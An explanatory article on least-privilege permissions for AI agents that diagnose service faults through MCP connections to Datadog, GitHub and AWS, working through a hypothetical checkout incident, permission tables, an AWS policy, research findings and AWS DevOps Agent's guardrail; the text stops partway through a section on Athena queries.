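# Least-privilege access for AI agents connected to company monitoring and code systems

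## How an AI agent gets access to monitoring and code systems

Companies that run online services record how those services behave so that engineers can find the cause when one slows down or fails. Many now use an AI agent for part of that search, meaning a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and chooses each call itself. At Honeycomb, a monitoring company, agents make nearly 20% of monthly interactive queries. Austin Parker, its director of AI strategy, gave that figure in the July release announcement of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to other software.

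Diagnosing a fault means finding its cause by reading metrics, logs, traces, configuration and code, without changing anything. Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program holds only the permissions its task needs, so an agent diagnosing a fault would have read-only access. But agents often run with broader access through a personal credential, which is a token or key that carries some or all of one employee's permissions. Engineers can usually change the systems they look after, so an agent with an engineer's credential usually can too.

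### What the connected systems hold

Monitoring systems collect several kinds of record. Metrics are numbers measured over time, such as requests per second or memory in use. Logs are lines of text that a program writes as it runs, such as an error message with a time and a customer number. A trace follows one request through every service it touches and shows how long each took. Alerts notify an engineer when a metric crosses a limit, and the rules that trigger them are often called monitors.

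Datadog, which sells monitoring software, covers all of these in its default set of agent tools, along with dashboards, incidents, hosts and a few other kinds of record. Through the same connection, optional sets also let an agent make changes by updating feature flags (switches that turn parts of a product on or off) and running automated workflows. Another set, in preview, lets the agent read files and run read-only commands directly on the customer's own machines.

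A code system such as GitHub or GitLab stores source code and its change history in repositories. It also holds pull requests, which are proposed changes with the reviewers' discussion, and build runs, which are automatic jobs that test and deploy the code. The code system also stores the passwords and keys that build runs need to reach other systems. A diagnosis that starts in the monitoring system often continues in the code system, because a recent code change may have caused the fault.

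### One request from question to answer

Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. A vendor writes an MCP server, a program that offers its system's functions to AI agents as tools, and any AI application that supports the protocol can then call them. In July 2026, the MCP project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey of the field by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

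Suppose an engineer at an online shop has connected a coding agent to Datadog and asks it why checkout has been slow since two o'clock. The following steps come from the Model Context Protocol's architecture guide (2026) and Datadog's description of its own server.

1. The application has already asked the MCP server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema of the inputs that the tool accepts. The application merges the lists from all connected servers and puts them before the model together with the question.
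2. The model outputs a tool call. It consists of a tool name, here `search_datadog_logs`, and arguments, here a query for errors from the checkout service after 14:00. The model cannot send this anywhere. The application intercepts the call and routes it to the right server.
3. The part of the application that holds the connection, the MCP client, attaches the engineer's token and sends the call over the network. The token travels with every request.
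4. The MCP server checks the token. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization specification, a server that gets an invalid or expired token answers with error 401. If the token is valid but too narrow, the server should answer with error 403 and name the scopes that the operation requires.
5. Datadog's server forwards the engineer's credentials to Datadog's APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to its systems. Those apply the same access rules as they would if the engineer had opened the website. For tools that change something, the server also checks the write permission on each call.
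6. The matching log lines go back to the application, which adds them to the conversation. The model reads them and outputs either another call or an answer.

An investigation repeats steps 2 to 6 many times. Datadog allows bursts of 50 tool calls in ten seconds, too fast for a person to look at each one.

The server in step 4 receives the tool name and arguments without the engineer's question or the model's reasoning. Datadog can therefore check whether this engineer may read these logs, but it cannot determine whether the logs are related to a slow checkout.

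Datadog's control also ends when the results leave its server. After that, the AI application and its model determine what reaches the model's provider, under the company's contract with that provider. A company that wants to keep customer addresses from the provider has to limit what the MCP server returns. Datadog records each call in its audit log, with the tool name, arguments, user and application.

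Some connections don't need a browser login. A local MCP server runs on the engineer's machine, reads its credential from the settings there and attaches it to the requests it sends. An agent can also call the monitoring system's API directly with a key. In both cases, the monitoring or code system still checks the credential. The MCP server itself may not require authorization, because the protocol makes it optional.

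### The vocabulary of access control

Much of the language for these checks is fifty years old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading rather than writing. The table gives the terms as engineers use them now. Several of its examples come from Datadog's list of role permissions and *Authorization scopes for OAuth clients*.

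| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Establishing who or what sent a request | The engineer logs in to Datadog before connecting the agent |
| Authorization | Deciding whether the sender may do what the request asks | Datadog rejects a read-only user's call to a tool that creates monitors |
| Permission | The right to perform one kind of operation on one set of resources | Monitors Read, the right to view alert rules |
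| Role | A named set of permissions that an administrator assigns to people | Datadog's Read Only Role can view the settings for incoming trace data; editing them takes the Admin Role |
| Token | A string that a program presents to a system to prove what it may do | The personal access token that an engineer pastes into an agent's configuration file |
| Scope | A named bundle of permissions that limits the uses of a token | `apm_read` covers reading traces, but not `create_webhooks`, which covers setting up messages to outside addresses |
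| API key | A string, usually long-lived, that identifies the calling account or program | A key that an agent on a server sends with each call, because nobody is there to log in |
| OAuth consent | A user's approval, on the system's own login page, of an application's request for access; the system then issues a token and the application never handles the password | OpenAI's Codex opens the browser, and the engineer approves its access to Datadog |
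| Refresh token | A string that an application exchanges for a new token when the old one expires | An agent that an engineer connected on Monday still works on Friday without another login |

Authentication does little to show whether a call is appropriate. Surapani and colleagues note that a valid token proves that a request comes from a known program, but not that the operation fits the current task. API keys are the weakest case because anyone who has the key can use it, and the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from an attacker who has copied it. OAuth tokens are better because they carry scopes and an expiry time, but a scope such as `files.read` still does not specify which files the task concerns or when the task is over.

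Keys remain common, partly because they work on servers where no one can click through a consent page. In a Microsoft blog post, *Get started with Datadog MCP server in Azure SRE Agent*, dbandaru (2026) connects Microsoft's diagnostic agent to Datadog with an API key and an application key. A scoped application key can carry any Datadog permission, whereas OAuth applications can receive only a limited set of scopes.

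An agent can take an action only if every applicable limit allows it. To read alert rules through Datadog's MCP server, a user needs both the general `mcp_read` permission and the specific Monitors Read permission. Changes need `mcp_write` plus the matching write permission. Datadog's Standard Role includes `mcp_read` and `mcp_write` by default. If an engineer with that role connects an agent to look at logs, the agent can also create monitors or mute hosts, provided the role allows those changes and no administrator has turned off the write tools. The database company MongoDB also warns its users that they cannot delegate only part of their permissions, so an AI application acting for them can reach anything their role allows unless their company gives the agent its own account.

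### Least privilege, and why an agent strains it

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Four decades later, Levchenko (2017) still showed students the original page in *CSE 127*, a computer security course at the University of California San Diego. The main reason the page gives for the rule is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. The rule also shortens any later inquiry, because fewer programs could have misused a given permission. A related principle is that the system should check every access to every object, which is why an MCP client sends the token each time. Another is that programs and users should start with no access and receive permissions for a reason, because a mistake in such a system tends to block something, which people notice.

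Least privilege is easy to apply to an ordinary program. A script that reads last night's error counts and emails a summary makes two kinds of call, and an engineer can list both before the script runs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses phone apps as its comparison. An Android developer selects the app's permissions in advance, and anyone with the code can check whether the app needs them. An agent's permissions can't be checked this way, because they depend on a task described in ordinary language rather than in code.

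In one example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab that the work is finished. The smallest sufficient policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write. Someone or something has to derive the new policy while the agent's working memory contains text from the issue page, which an outsider may have written. Wiping the memory first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

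Diagnosis is harder because even a precise question does not determine which calls the agent will need to make. In the checkout example, if the logs show that a database has stopped answering, the agent next calls the database monitoring system. If the errors began with a new release, it calls the repository instead. Nobody can know at two o'clock which one it will need. Surapani and colleagues observe that developers are tempted to deal with this by giving the agent every tool and a broad credential at the start.

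An MCP server can also announce new or altered tools while it runs, after the engineer has approved the connection, and the application then updates what the model can call. This can expand the agent's access without anyone deploying new code. Surapani and colleagues recommend requiring a new approval whenever the tools change, which seems right for tools with write access but excessive for a reworded description.

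The Model Context Protocol specification includes a partial solution called step-up authorization. The agent starts with few scopes. When a call fails with error 403, the client requests a new token with the missing scopes and tries again. This suits tasks whose access needs become clear only as the agent works. However, the client requests its earlier scopes along with the new ones, and the procedure has no step for removing scopes the agent no longer needs. The agent's initial access can also be broad, because if the server's first refusal names no scopes, the client requests all those the server advertises. That list is meant to contain only the minimum needed for basic functions, so the breadth of access depends on how carefully the server's developer wrote it.

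### Five levels at which a company can limit an agent

Least privilege can apply to more than a token's scopes. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and distinguish five levels: the inventory of tools, the individual call, its arguments, the data it returns, and delegation to other agents.

The inventory determines which tools are visible to the model. Datadog lets users select sets of tools in the server's address or remove single tools by name. Selecting sets is safer than enabling everything and excluding the write tools, because exclusion requires the user to know the name of every write tool. If a name is misspelt, Datadog's server gives a warning but leaves the tool enabled.

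A call-level check determines whether the agent's current step requires the tool. For example, an agent may have a tool for muting alerts but no reason to call it while searching logs. Surapani and colleagues describe two research systems that work at this level. Progent checks every call against written policies on tool names and arguments, and AgenTRIM narrows the set of available tools at each step.

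The same permitted tool can do very different things depending on its arguments. A log search, for example, can cover one service for one hour or the whole company for a year. Since the July 2026 version of MCP, each request carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway (a checkpoint between the agent and the server) can allow or refuse tools without reading the request body. But the arguments are in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers cannot distinguish the narrow search from the broad one.

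A company can also restrict the data returned to the model, for example by redacting sensitive fields. Datadog's restriction queries limit a role to the logs that match a filter. Datadog also truncates long responses to save space in the model's input, but this doesn't protect the data, because the shortened response includes instructions for requesting the rest.

One agent may delegate part of its task to another. If the second agent only has to summarise logs, it should not inherit the first agent's permission to change monitors. It can easily inherit that permission if both agents use the same token.

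Designers must also choose where to put the check at each level, and Surapani and colleagues find the same trade-off throughout. A check close to the model can take the task into account but is easier to bypass, while one close to the data is hard to bypass but must often rely only on the credential holder's name. They therefore recommend several layers of checks. The access systems of the large cloud providers already restrict which categories of tool an agent may call, but the agent's credential does not record which user's task justifies a call.

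Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the finer controls, so it is hard to say how well they work. Surapani and colleagues argue that a test should count wrongly refused calls, delay and the burden on users, as well as the attacks a control stops. For a diagnostic agent, the wrongly refused calls may matter most, since each can halt an investigation while customers are waiting at the checkout.

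## The permissions one incident investigation needs

The incident in this section is hypothetical, but the permission names are real. An online shop deploys a new version of its checkout service at 13:48. Twelve minutes later, the share of checkout requests that fail rises from 0.2% to 6%, and the engineer on call asks an agent to find out why. The shop monitors its services with Datadog, keeps its code on GitHub and runs checkout on AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs customers' code on servers Amazon manages.

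### The agent's questions in order

The agent starts with the alert. Datadog has a tool that returns alert rules with their status and thresholds. It requires Monitors Read (`monitors_read`) as well as `mcp_read`. In the example, only the rule for checkout errors is firing.

The agent counts errors by endpoint to see which part of checkout is failing. An endpoint is an address at which a service accepts one kind of request, such as a request to apply a voucher or to pay. Datadog calculates these counts from traces, so the agent needs the APM Read permission (`apm_read`) for application performance monitoring. Nearly all the errors come from the payment endpoint.

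The agent then searches the logs for errors from that endpoint. This takes two permissions, Logs Read Data and Logs Read Index Data. Datadog lists the second as a legacy permission that the first supersedes, but a role still needs both. Most of the errors are timeouts while waiting for a database connection.

The errors began soon after a release, so the agent next looks for the deployment in GitHub. A classic personal access token has broad scopes and works in every repository its owner can access, while a fine-grained token is limited to selected repositories and has a separate access level for each permission. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deployments*, a fine-grained token needs the Deployments permission at read level to list deployments. Each record gives the time, the environment (such as production or staging) and the identifier of the deployed commit, which is a saved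 set of code changes. GitHub doesn't deploy the code itself, so the list is empty if the company's deployment tools don't create these records. In that case, the agent can look for deployment notices among Datadog's events, which requires the Events Read and Timeseries Query permissions.

The agent can use the commit identifier to read the code change. The Contents permission covers the files and commits, and the Pull requests permission covers the reviewers' discussion. *What permissions does the GitHub Personal Access Token need?* (Chickering) lists these two and Metadata for a product feature that reviews code changes. Read access is enough for a diagnosis. In the example, the new version keeps fewer database connections open than the old one, which would explain the timeouts.

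The agent also checks whether the build passed its tests. To list build runs, including those for a single commit, it needs the Actions permission at read level, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for workflow runs*. To repeat a run, it needs Actions at write level. A classic token needs the `repo` scope just to list a private repository's runs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) counts about 40 tools that an agent can use with that scope, 16 of which can write.

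An agent with the right token may still be unable to look at the build. GitHub's MCP server turns on its tools for repositories, issues and pull requests by default, but someone has to enable the Actions tools.

Finally, the agent checks Lambda, because a function that runs out of memory may stop before it logs the reason. AWS names each permission after a service and an operation. `lambda:GetFunctionConfiguration` lets the agent read a function's settings, `cloudwatch:GetMetricData` lets it read metrics, and `logs:FilterLogEvents` lets it search logs stored in AWS. In its guide to limiting AWS DevOps Agent, its own agent for investigating incidents, AWS recommends listing such read actions individually.

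### The resulting grant

In the table, "grant" marks a limit that the system enforces. "Query" marks a limit that exists only in the agent's request, so the permission itself would allow broader access. Every Datadog row also needs `mcp_read`.

| Question | System | Permission | Resource limit | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which alert fired? | Datadog | `monitors_read` | Rules tagged `service:checkout` (query) | Current status |
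| Which endpoint is failing? | Datadog | `apm_read` | Traces of checkout (query) | 13:30 to 14:10 (query) |
| Which errors are in the logs? | Datadog | `logs_read_data` and `logs_read_index_data` | Logs of checkout (grant) | 13:45 to 14:10 (query) |
| Which deployment came before the errors? | GitHub | Deployments: read | Checkout repository (grant); production (query) | None, as the list has no date filter |
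| What did the code change do? | GitHub | Contents: read; Pull requests: read | Checkout repository (grant) | The deployed commit (query) |
| Did the build pass? | GitHub | Actions: read | Checkout repository (grant) | Runs for that commit (query) |
| Did the function's settings change? | AWS | `lambda:GetFunctionConfiguration` | Functions named `production-checkout-*` in one region (grant) | Current settings |
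| Did the function run out of memory or time? | AWS | `cloudwatch:GetMetricData` and `logs:FilterLogEvents` | One region for metrics; checkout's log groups for logs (grant) | 13:30 to 14:10 (query) |

None of the permissions in the table lets the agent change anything. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look after running services, has a similar list of read tools, covering alerts, metrics, logs, traces, source code, the map of which service calls which, and the state of the running software. The benchmark doesn't penalise an agent for these reads. Calls that intervene count towards a risk score, and for some of them the agent must cite an incident it has already reported. The benchmark also forbids reading secrets, even though doing so changes nothing.

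Datadog's ready-made roles don't match the permissions in the table. The Read Only Role also lets a user view security signals, cloud costs and recordings of terminal sessions. The shop therefore needs a custom role. Datadog advises administrators to remove the ready-made role from the same account, because the new limits don't fully apply while the account still has it.

Datadog adds Monitors Read and APM Read to every role by default, including custom ones, though an administrator can remove them. Every role also comes with Metrics Read, Timeseries Query, Events Read and Hosts Read, which a company can remove only if it joins a preview called Minimal Access Roles. So without the preview, an agent restricted to checkout's logs can still query metrics from the rest of the company.

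### Four ways to narrow a grant

#### By operation

The simplest limit is to let the agent read data but not change it. In Datadog, the shop gives the agent's role `mcp_read` and leaves out `mcp_write`. Even the default tools include nine that create, edit, delete or restore notebooks, which are documents that combine text and graphs. On GitHub, the shop sets each permission to read, and in AWS it lists the read actions by name. A pattern such as `lambda:Get*` is shorter, but it would also allow any Lambda action beginning with "Get" that AWS adds later. AWS advises against wildcards, although its own example of a regional limit uses several.

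An operation that only reads can still require a write permission. GitHub (2023) added a response header, `x-accepted-github-permissions`, which lists the permissions a request accepts. GitHub's example is a request to list a project's collaborators, which requires write permission on repository projects or admin permission on organisation projects. An engineer can use the header to build a narrow grant by running the planned requests once, noting what each one requires and issuing a token with only those permissions.

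#### By resource name or tag

A fine-grained GitHub token can be limited to the checkout repository. An AWS policy can name one resource or use a pattern that matches several, but a pattern works only if teams name resources consistently. For example, a function called `prod-checkout-payments` would not match the pattern `production-checkout-*`, so the agent could not read its settings.

Tags are labels that a company can attach to its resources regardless of their names. AWS gives an example policy that lets the agent describe only virtual servers with the tag `Environment=production`. Some AWS actions can't be limited by tag, so the shop should test such a policy before relying on it.

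In Datadog, a restriction query can confine the role to logs with the tag `service:checkout`. The restriction applies only within the log product, so the agent may still be able to use `apm_read` to read traces from other services.

#### By region or environment

AWS divides its data centres into regions, and a policy can refuse any request to a region outside a list. If the shop runs everything in one region, this limit can't separate one of its systems from another. Limiting access by environment is often better, because an agent investigating a production fault rarely needs data from staging. AWS has no single setting for environment, so the shop has to use names, tags or a separate account.

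On GitHub, the environment is only a search filter. A token that can list production deployments can also list the repository's staging deployments.

#### By time

The investigation needs about forty minutes of records, but hardly any of the permissions can be limited to that period. GitHub lets the agent request build runs from a date range, but the agent chooses the range, and the same token works for last year's runs. An expiry time limits how long the agent can use a token, not the age of the records it can read.

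To enforce a time window, the shop would need a gateway that checks the arguments of each call and rejects searches that go back too far. The window would have to be long, because some faults begin days before anyone notices them.

### An AWS policy, line by line

This fragment combines limits by operation, name and region. It adapts examples from AWS's guide to the checkout case.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
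  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "lambda:GetFunctionConfiguration",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:*:*:function:production-checkout-*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": { "aws:RequestedRegion": "us-east-1" }
    }
  }]
}
```

- `Version` identifies the edition of AWS's policy language. It isn't the date of this policy.
- `Statement` holds the rules. This policy has one.
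- `Effect` makes the rule a permission. AWS refuses anything that no rule allows, so the policy doesn't have to list what the agent may not do.
- `Action` names the one operation allowed, which is reading a function's settings. Changing them is a different action.
- `Resource` limits the rule to functions whose names begin with `production-checkout-`. The first two asterisks stand for any region and any account.
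- `Condition` narrows the region again. AWS allows the request only if it goes to `us-east-1`, in Virginia.

The shop attaches the policy to the role that the agent uses in AWS. Metrics and logs need rules of their own.

### When the cause lies outside the boundary

With this grant, the agent has a convincing explanation. The new version keeps fewer database connections open, requests are timing out while they wait for one, and the errors began twelve minutes after the release. The agent recommends rolling back to the old version. The engineer does so at 14:20, but the error rate stays at 6%.

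The actual cause is in a database that checkout shares with other services. At 13:58 the finance team's reporting job began a long update and locked part of the orders table, so other programs had to wait to change that part. Each payment waiting for the lock occupied a connection, until none were left for new requests. The smaller number of connections in the new version was harmless by itself.

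Each limit kept some of the evidence from the agent:

- The lock is visible in Datadog's Database Monitoring, which takes another permission, `dbm_read`, and another set of tools.
- The reporting job's logs don't have the tag `service:checkout`.
- Its function is called `production-reporting-daily`, so the AWS policy doesn't cover it.
- Its code is in another repository.

The agent could query the database's processor and memory use, but both looked normal because a program waiting for a lock uses little of either.

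AWS warns in its guide that an agent may miss causes in supporting infrastructure if a company restricts its access too narrowly. AWS recommends including everything the application depends on, such as networks, load balancers, databases, caches and the access rules themselves. This would have covered the shared database but perhaps not the reporting job, because checkout doesn't depend on that job and only uses the same database. To explain a fault in a shared system, an agent may need to read about every service that uses it, which in many companies is a large share of all services.

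Some gaps are also hard to notice. If the agent asks AWS for the reporting function's settings, it gets an error and can tell the engineer that it lacked access. But a log search under a restriction query returns only the lines the role may read, so an empty result could mean either that there were no matching lines or that the agent isn't allowed to see the matching lines.

A dependency map would help here. AWS DevOps Agent's map of an application can include resources the agent has no permission to inspect, so an engineer can see that a database exists and that the agent hasn't examined it. In Datadog, Service Catalog Read lets an agent look up which services call which. This permission would not have revealed the lock, but it might have led the agent to report that several services share the database and that it could not check them, which would have been a good reason to look there before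 undoing the release.

### What narrow access costs in practice

The closest measurement comes from *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026), which followed a coding agent, Claude Code, through eight database incidents in a real company's system for sending marketing messages. The agent had wide access to the development environment but narrow access to production, where it could search only some of the logs. It could write database queries, but a person had to run them through a read-only connection and return the results.

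Five of the incidents depended on several operations running at once, as in the checkout example. In all five, the agent began with a wrong explanation and lacked access to evidence it needed. Missing access was the only obstacle in one case. In the other four, the agent also made a reasoning error, such as holding on to an early theory. The remaining three incidents required no access beyond what the agent already had.

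In one of the five, part of the program held a lock on a database row while its own next step waited for the same row. The agent's first fix made the program save its result earlier, but the logs showed 12 more failures in six minutes. Only the third fix worked. For each wrong guess of this kind, the team had to deploy a change and wait to see whether the errors stopped.

The missing permissions were mostly for read access, including live views of locks and complete reports of deadlocks, in which two operations each wait for the other. Having a person run the queries worked poorly because a short lock could be gone before the result came back. For the same reason, permissions alone would not have been enough. Pinto proposes a recorder that saves locks and deadlocks as they occur, a safe interface for querying production, and a way to replay its workload.

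This study is Pinto's own account of eight incidents at a company where he worked, and he directed the agent himself. He could not repeat an incident with wider access to see whether the agent would have done better. An open-weight model from DeepSeek handled about 79% of the model calls and Claude Opus about 17%, and Pinto makes no claim about whether a different model would have avoided the errors. The study is good evidence that narrow access can make an agent's investigations worse, but it can't show how much a stronger model would reduce that effect.

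A second study had a much better result with read-only access. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. The agent correctly identified the cause of all ten faults introduced in the study. About 91% of its tool calls succeeded. Two of the failed calls occurred because the agent had no credential for the development accounts it tried to inspect, but it still reached a correct diagnosis.

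The results are compatible. The agent in *ARGUS* could read the cluster's state, metrics, logs and messaging system, and the test faults were of kinds that show up there. Pinto's hardest incidents left evidence where the agent could not reach it, or left none. Narrow permissions hinder an investigation little when the cause is in a system the agent can access, but nobody knows whether it is when the investigation starts.

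#### Which kinds of data matter

A company might instead save on access by withholding a whole kind of record. Several research teams have tested this by removing one kind at a time:

- *MicroRCA-Agent* (2025) reports a score of 42.78 with metrics alone, 31.09 with traces alone and 23.59 with logs alone.
- In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), models without metrics were much worse at locating a fault, and models without logs were worse at identifying its type. Removing traces often improved accuracy, apparently because the models found them distracting.
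- In *EviRCA* (2026), removing traces cut the share of correct diagnoses by 45.1 percentage points on a telecom system but by only 3.7 points on a bank's.

The shop therefore can't decide from published averages whether its agent needs `apm_read`, but it could test this by replaying some of its past incidents with and without traces. More data often helps. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026), several methods diagnosed faults better when given events, metrics and the state of the running system as well as logs.

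These experiments are only a partial guide to permissions. They removed traces for every service, whereas a permission boundary usually leaves all the records for one service and none for a neighbouring service. The shop would need a comparison of the same incidents under a narrow and a wide boundary, and none of the experiments made one.

#### Why wider access may not be enough

An agent can also overlook evidence that it has permission to read. *SREGym* (2026) describes a test in which the fault was a missing setting in the frontend, the part of an application that users see. Two agents, Stratus and Claude Code, did not inspect the frontend in any run. They found something else that looked wrong, reported it as the cause and stopped. The checkout agent could make the same mistake even with full access to the database, because the recent release is already a plausible cause.

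Scores for correct diagnoses can hide this problem. *Incident-Arena* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents identified the root cause with an accuracy of 0.76 but scored only 0.38 for supporting the diagnosis with evidence. Some of the correct answers were evidently guesses. An agent that guesses well may appear to need little access until an incident has an unusual cause and the agent needs evidence to find it.

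A company can reduce the harm from both problems by making the agent report what it hasn't checked. The agent in *ARGUS* has to cite evidence for each claim, list the records it could not retrieve and write "Unknown" where evidence is missing. The software also rejects a final report that lacks the minimum evidence required for that type of alert. If the alert is about a program that keeps crashing, for example, the agent must have checked the program's state and logs.

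The shop could require evidence about the database whenever checkout error messages include a reference to a database connection. The agent would then have to ask for access or tell the engineer that it had none. That would add a few minutes to the investigation, less time than the unnecessary rollback took.

The shop could also grant `dbm_read` permanently. This seems reasonable for a service that handles payments, because the permission doesn't let the agent change anything and database faults are a fairly common cause of failed payments. Permanent access to the reporting job's logs and code is harder to justify, because few checkout incidents would involve them and the engineer can grant access once the lock points to that job.

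## How AWS and Azure set permissions for their diagnostic agents

A company can use a cloud provider's own agent and start from the permissions that come with it, rather than assemble them from three systems' lists as the online shop in the last section had to. AWS DevOps Agent became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Document history* (2026), whose newest entries call it AWS Ops Agent. Microsoft's equivalent is Azure SRE Agent, named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Each has an agent identity, which is the agent's own account with its own permissions, so neither normally runs on an engineer's personal credential.

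### The roles that AWS DevOps Agent uses

An AWS role works like an account without a password. A trust policy determines which people and services may assume the role, and separate policies determine what it can do. When a person or service assumes the role, AWS issues temporary credentials with the role's permissions.

AWS gives the agent a primary account role for the AWS account where an administrator sets it up, and a secondary account role for each additional account. If the shop kept checkout in one account and the finance team's reports in another, it would connect the reports account through a secondary role. A separate web application role lets engineers see the findings and doesn't affect what the agent can inspect. The administrator groups the accounts and connected tools into an Agent Space, which has its own configuration and permissions.

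The trust policy on the agent's roles lets its service, `aidevops.amazonaws.com`, assume them. Because every AWS customer's agents use the same service, someone at another company who knew a role's name could otherwise set up an agent to use it, and the service would make the request for them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. AWS prevents it with two conditions in the trust policy, `aws:SourceAccount` and `aws:SourceArn`, which together restrict the role to Agent Spaces in the customer's own account.

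Until July, the secondary roles trusted the primary role, so anyone who obtained the primary role's credentials could have tried to use them to enter the other accounts. On 8 July, according to AWS's *What's new* (2026), AWS changed the secondary roles to trust the service directly, with conditions for the primary account and its Agent Space. Since August, an administrator who connects a secondary account also needs `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to a service.

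An agent can now reach many accounts after a single setup step. In November, AWS added a way to connect all or part of an organisation (the group of accounts that one company manages together) to one Agent Space. In December, it added constellations, which link Agent Spaces to each other. Both features could help diagnose a fault like the reporting job's lock, where the cause and the symptoms may be in different accounts.

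### What the default policy allows

By default, the agent's role has a policy called `AIDevOpsAgentAccessPolicy`, which replaced a preview policy in March. AWS writes and updates this managed policy, and customers can attach it but not edit it.

Most of the policy is a long list of actions that describe, list or get something, and the list applies to every resource in the account. The shop's agent could therefore read the settings of any Lambda function, whatever its name. The version in AWS's May user guide (AWS, 2026) also covers video packaging, email sending and virtual desktops, which have little to do with checkout.

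The policy is more restrictive about the contents of these systems. It lets the agent list a company's stored secrets but not read their values. The agent can read a storage bucket's settings but not the files in it. An exception is `ssm:GetParameters`, which returns the configuration values that applications keep in AWS Systems Manager.

The default permissions also include some writes. `support:CreateCase` lets the agent open a case with AWS's support staff. When a customer sets up the agent from the Support Center, AWS attaches a second policy that lets the agent create a role for AWS Resource Explorer, a search tool the agent uses to map the account. The second policy names that role, so the agent can't use the policy to create others.

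AWS warns that only the policies restrict what the agent can reach, and that the agent may be able to read resources that don't appear on the map.

### The guardrail that caps the role

An administrator in a hurry may attach a much broader policy than the agent needs. AWS therefore adds a guardrail. Each time the agent assumes a role, the service supplies a session policy, a temporary list of permissions that applies only to those credentials. AWS allows an action only if both the role's policies and the session policy allow it:

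effective permissions = role's policies ∩ guardrail

If the shop attaches AdministratorAccess, the AWS policy that allows every action on every resource, the agent still can't shut down a server or delete a database item, because the guardrail doesn't allow `ec2:TerminateInstances` or `dynamodb:DeleteItem`. The guardrail also doesn't add permissions to a narrow role. With the checkout policy from the last section, the agent could still read only the settings of checkout's functions.

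The guardrail covers the default policy and a set of optional permissions that a customer can add to the role. AWS has expanded the optional set quickly. Takayama (2026) compared it with the June list in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*.

- In late May, the optional permissions covered two services. One was S3, AWS's file storage, and the other was Direct Connect, which links a company's own network to AWS.
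- By 25 June they covered five. The additions were Athena, which runs database queries over stored files, Glue, which keeps descriptions of the data, and KMS, which decrypts it.
- By 31 July they covered eight. AWS had added individual log records, the contents of DynamoDB tables, messages in support cases and single Systems Manager parameters, and had moved Direct Connect into the default policy.
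- On 5 August, AWS extended the guardrail to every action in its general ReadOnlyAccess policy, plus starting and stopping Athena queries and decrypting data.

AWS created its *ReadOnlyAccess* policy in 2015 and had reached version 185 by May 2026, an average of about one version every three weeks. If the guardrail follows each new version, the maximum permissions it allows will keep growing.

This matters most to a company that attaches a broad policy, such as AdministratorAccess, to the agent's role and relies on the guardrail to limit it. The agent can then do whatever the guardrail allows. This summer, such an agent became able to read the contents of DynamoDB tables without anyone at the company changing a setting. If the company had listed the allowed actions itself, the agent would not have gained that access until someone edited the list.

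The role can also list an action that the guardrail blocks, so an administrator who checks only the role would overestimate the agent's access. For example, AWS's May guide includes `logs:GetLogEvents`, which reads log entries, in a sample narrow policy. That action wasn't among the optional permissions, and AWS didn't add it to the default policy until 24 June, so the guardrail should have blocked it before then.

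### Nine versions in fourteen weeks

The default policy has changed almost as fast as the guardrail. The table follows Takayama's record of its versions.

| Version | Date in 2026 | What AWS changed |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | 26 March | First version |
| v2 | 23 April | Allowed all describe, get and list actions for database performance data; added the list of service quotas |
| v3 | 7 May | Allowed all get actions for cost data, in place of two named ones |
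| v4 | 11 May | Nothing; identical to v3 |
| v5 | 1 June | Added findings from Security Hub, which collects security warnings, and the resources affected by AWS's own outages |
| v6 | 6 June | Added the agent's own stored files and all get actions for Resilience Hub |
| v7 | 24 June | Added log events, findings from two more security services, the results of commands run on servers, user names and budgets; moved write actions into a separate statement |
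| v8 | 26 June | Added certificates, cost reports, details of AI models, server capacity data and 14 Glue actions |
| v9 | 2 July | Added nine Direct Connect actions, Glue tables and partitions, two storage settings and the list of API domain names |

Takayama found that v7 through v9 of the policy only added permissions. Some help diagnose faults, such as access to log events in v7 and network connections in v9. Others suit new uses of the product, such as access to cost reports, which Takayama expects to be useful for cost analysis. The shop's checkout agent doesn't do cost analysis, but it would get access to the reports anyway because AWS applies the current version to every role that has the policy attached. A company that checked the policy in May would therefore have to check it again in July.

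Access can also widen without a new version, because v2, v3, v6 and v7 added wildcards such as `ce:Get*`.

The latest version on 31 July was v9. AWS's change logs, which run to 2 December, list no later version, but they also omit v2 to v9, so there may be a newer one. An administrator can check with the command `aws iam list-policy-versions`.

### Two attempts to run an Athena query

Takayama also tested the guardrail by asking the agent to count recent events in a company's CloudTrail logs, which record who called which AWS action. The logs were files in S3. To query them, Athena looks up the table's description in Glue, scans the files, and saves the answer to another file in S3.

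In June, the agent had permission to start an Athena query, but the guardrail blocked the lookups in Glue, so Athena couldn't find the table.

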